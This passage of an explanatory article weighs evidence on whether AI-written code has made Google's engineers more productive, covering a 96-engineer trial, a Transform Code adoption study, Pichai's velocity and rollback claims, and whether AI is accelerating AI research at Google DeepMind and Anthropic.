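But code generation also improved more than the forecast implied. AI's share of new code has reached 75% by Google's count, and agents now write entire programs. The Free Press Journal reported that the team behind the Gemini app for macOS went from an idea to a working prototype in a few days, which involved new code rather than maintenance. On a slide in the July talk, Schillings rated AI at 95% for writing code, 45% for planning changes across a codebase and 25% for decisions about architecture. The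 slide gave no method for these scores, so they are best read as one executive's opinion, but they are lowest for the kinds of work where Chandra and Tabachnyk had expected the next benefits.

The comparison has also become harder to make because agents maintain code by generating it. Migrating a model is maintenance, but the new lines it produces may also count toward the 75%, and Google hasn't said how much of that figure comes from migrations and repairs.

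## Has more AI-written code made Google's engineers more productive?

AI has probably made Google's engineers more productive, but by much less than you might expect from its share of the code. The main estimates range from 10% to 21%, and each measures something different: speed on one task, changelists per month, or company-wide "velocity".

AI's share of code characters is only a proxy for productivity because it measures the typing AI replaces but not the time engineers spend reading suggestions. In March 2025, engineers accepted 45% of code completions, so they looked at about 2.2 suggestions for each one they kept. The average accepted suggestion had 62 characters, which take about 19 seconds to type at 200 characters per minute. If an engineer needs 3 seconds to judge each suggestion, judging 2.2 of them takes 7 seconds, and the net saving is 12 seconds. At 9 seconds each, judging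 them takes 20 seconds and the saving is gone, even though AI's share of the characters is the same.

Longer suggestions take longer to check. Tabachnyk and colleagues called reviewing a "key time cost" of Transform Code, which can edit many lines in several files. They changed the display to highlight only the lines the AI had edited and to label moved lines as moved. In a randomized experiment, the new display reduced review time by 7%.

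Coding is also only part of the job, so a gain in coding speed saves a much smaller share of the week.

### A randomized trial with 96 engineers

In June and July 2024, around the time of Chandra and Tabachnyk's post, Google recruited 96 of its software engineers for a trial. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of them to use code completion, Smart Paste and a feature that writes code from instructions. The other half switched all three off. Chandra co-wrote the paper.

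Everyone had the same task of building a service that stores log messages from a made-up product. They started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to write new code, update the build and test files, and get all the tests to pass.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others 114, a difference of 16%. But individual times ranged from 4 minutes to 4.5 hours, and with so few people in each group, the gap could be partly luck. The AI group also happened to include more people who code for at least five hours a day (44%, compared with 28%), and they were about 32% faster at the task.

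After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. This is more than the 16% gap between the averages because they analyzed the logarithm of each time, which gives less weight to a few very slow participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086). AI therefore probably saved time in the trial, but how much is uncertain.

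Timing stopped soon after the tests passed, so the result doesn't account for later faults or the time a colleague would need to review the code. Some engineers in the control group may also have been slower because they had lost tools they normally used. Paradis and colleagues acknowledged that they were evaluating their own team's products, which outsiders can't use.

Trials outside Google have produced very different results. Paradis and colleagues cite one in which developers recruited from a freelancing site completed a task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. They also cite a pooled analysis of 4,867 developers in which Copilot raised the number of submitted code changes by 26%. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up, reported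 in February 2026, suggested a speedup, but METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### More changelists per month

Tabachnyk and colleagues studied normal work over a longer period. They compared the roughly 36,000 developers who adopted Transform Code during 2024 with the 18,000 who didn't, using data from November 2023 to December 2024. They estimated that adopting the feature raised the number of changelists a developer submitted per month by 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.9% to 19.0%.

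Tabachnyk and colleagues compared how much adopters' and non-adopters' output changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing only the groups' output could mislead, because engineers who try new tools may have been more productive to begin with. Suppose adopters go from 10 changelists a month to 13, while non-adopters go from 8 to 9. The adopters gained 3 and the others gained 1, so the estimated effect of the feature is 2 extra changelists a month. The researchers did this separately for the adopters of each month and then averaged the results. They also adjusted for differences such as role, seniority, programming language and the usual size of a developer's changelists.

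The method assumes that, without the feature, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can compare the groups in the months before adoption. If future adopters had already been pulling ahead, the later gap would be weak evidence that the feature had an effect. Tabachnyk and colleagues found no significant difference in those months.

But the check can miss a change that happens at the same time as adoption. An engineer might spend the winter planning a project and start coding in April. She would then submit more changelists, and she would also be more likely to discover Transform Code because she would be editing code all day. The feature's estimated effect would include an increase that came from the new phase of her project. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and it is the main reason to be cautious about the 17.5%.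 The narrow confidence interval doesn't reduce the risk, because it covers only random variation.

They also found no significant change in active coding time per changelist, adjusted for the changelist's size, which makes this concern more serious. Suppose an engineer used to submit 20 changelists a month at three hours each, for 60 hours of coding. If she now submits 17.5% more changelists of the same size, still at three hours each, she spends about 70 hours. In this example, she gets more done only because she codes for longer.

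The extra hours might still be a benefit of AI if it saved engineers time elsewhere. Their searches for information outside the IDE became 3.6% shorter, but that is only about 22 seconds off a ten-minute search. Many adopters might also have just entered a busy coding phase. The estimate stayed roughly the same when Tabachnyk and colleagues left out people whose active coding time had changed a lot, which is evidence against that explanation. However, they didn't specify how much counted as a lot, so a moderate rise in coding hours could have remained in the data.

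The effect was largest in the first two months after adoption, then shrank but stayed positive. Tabachnyk and colleagues suggested that the tool's novelty might explain the early peak. A temporary coding phase would produce the same pattern. Either way, the later months are a better guide to the lasting benefit, which was probably below 17.5%.

This kind of study works only for features that people adopt at different times. Code completion runs automatically, so there was no comparable group of non-adopters. Google's best observational evidence on productivity therefore concerns a feature other than code completion, which supplied 50% of code characters in 2024.

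### Google's company-wide claims

In June 2025, Pichai estimated that Google's AI tools together had increased the company's engineering velocity by 10%, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He called this the most important metric and contrasted it with the roughly 30% of code that involved AI suggestions. He didn't define velocity, but the comparison is useful because he gave both figures himself, and the gain in speed was about a third of the share of code.

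Pichai's 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the Transform Code study. Adopters made up two-thirds of the developers in that study, so a 17.5% gain for them would raise the average by about 12% if both groups normally submit similar numbers of changelists. That would be a larger gain from one small editing feature than Pichai credited to all of Google's AI. Either the study's estimate is too high or velocity measures something other than changelists.

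By October 2026, Pichai preferred to talk about rollbacks, in which submitted code is withdrawn, usually because it caused a fault. According to Dominguez, he said in an interview that rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its latest model, and he took this as a sign that people were writing code better and more productively. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, and the interview was in the news by October 22, only about three weeks later, so the four weeks probably began when Google's own engineers received the model.

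Fewer rollbacks would mean that engineers weren't simply submitting more bad code, but the size of the benefit depends on how common rollbacks were before. If Google used to withdraw 3 of every 100 changes and now withdraws 2, only one more change in 100 stays in the code.

Four weeks is also very short for this measure, because some faults appear only after months and recent code has had less time to fail. If Google counts rollbacks by the date of withdrawal rather than the date the code was written, the total includes code that engineers wrote before they had the new model. Pichai gave no baseline or comparison group, and a quiet month or a change in testing could have contributed.

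In June 2026, 404 Media reported that Google's management was pushing AI for software development while many engineers questioned its usefulness from their own experience, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026). These complaints don't establish how common the problem was, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can misjudge how AI affects their own speed. But Pichai conceded in July that Google needed to improve at coding, according to Stanciuc's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026). The complaints and Pichai's concession both predate the new model, which he said solved problems for Google's developers that earlier models couldn't, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese report on the October interview.

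Higher productivity could lead a company to hire fewer engineers or to take on more projects. In the June 2025 interview, Pichai said that Google planned to hire more engineers the following year because it could do a growing range of things. He gave no number, and a plan doesn't show how many people Google later hired.

### Faster coding and steady AI progress

If AI speeds up engineers, it might also speed up the development of better AI. In October 2026, the month of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing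 power and organizational investment.

The finding that about 88% of code changes still needed human input is consistent with Pichai's claim that AI generates 75% of new code, because a change can need human input even if AI writes every line. For example, an engineer might tell an agent what to build, reject its first attempt and approve the second.

Much of Google's engineering isn't AI research. A faster migration in Google Ads or a quicker test fix at YouTube makes an engineer more productive without improving the next Gemini model.

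Even within AI research, writing code is only one stage. Suppose it takes up 30% of a project, and the rest goes to choosing experiments, training models and interpreting the results. If AI halves the coding time, the whole project still takes 85% as long as before. The saving could be smaller if finished code has to wait for free chips. Pichai said companies across the industry wished they had twice the computing power they had planned for. Google gives its most advanced research priority on its chips, but he indicated that its researchers also work within limits.

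Other sciences show a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours per week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to verify AI output. AI had made some stages easier, and the bottleneck had moved to later ones. These are self-reports from many fields, so they support the general mechanism but don't show that it explains Google DeepMind's result.

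A steady rate of progress also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If each improvement in a model is harder to find than the last, progress would slow unless researchers became more productive. AI might have helped just enough to keep the index rising at its old pace. To rule this out, Google DeepMind would need an estimate of its progress without AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the Google DeepMind executive who had announced Argon, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile fully with the October account, which attributed Argon's unusually good score to other causes. Kavukcuoglu may have meant newer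 work, or broader help than writing code. Without a newer measurement, the October finding deserves more weight, because it rests on an index tracked over time and his remark came without comparable evidence.

Google DeepMind's result may not apply to other companies. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, a Google competitor, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AI helps Anthropic's research more than Google's, or whether the two assessments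 differ mainly in how they measured progress.
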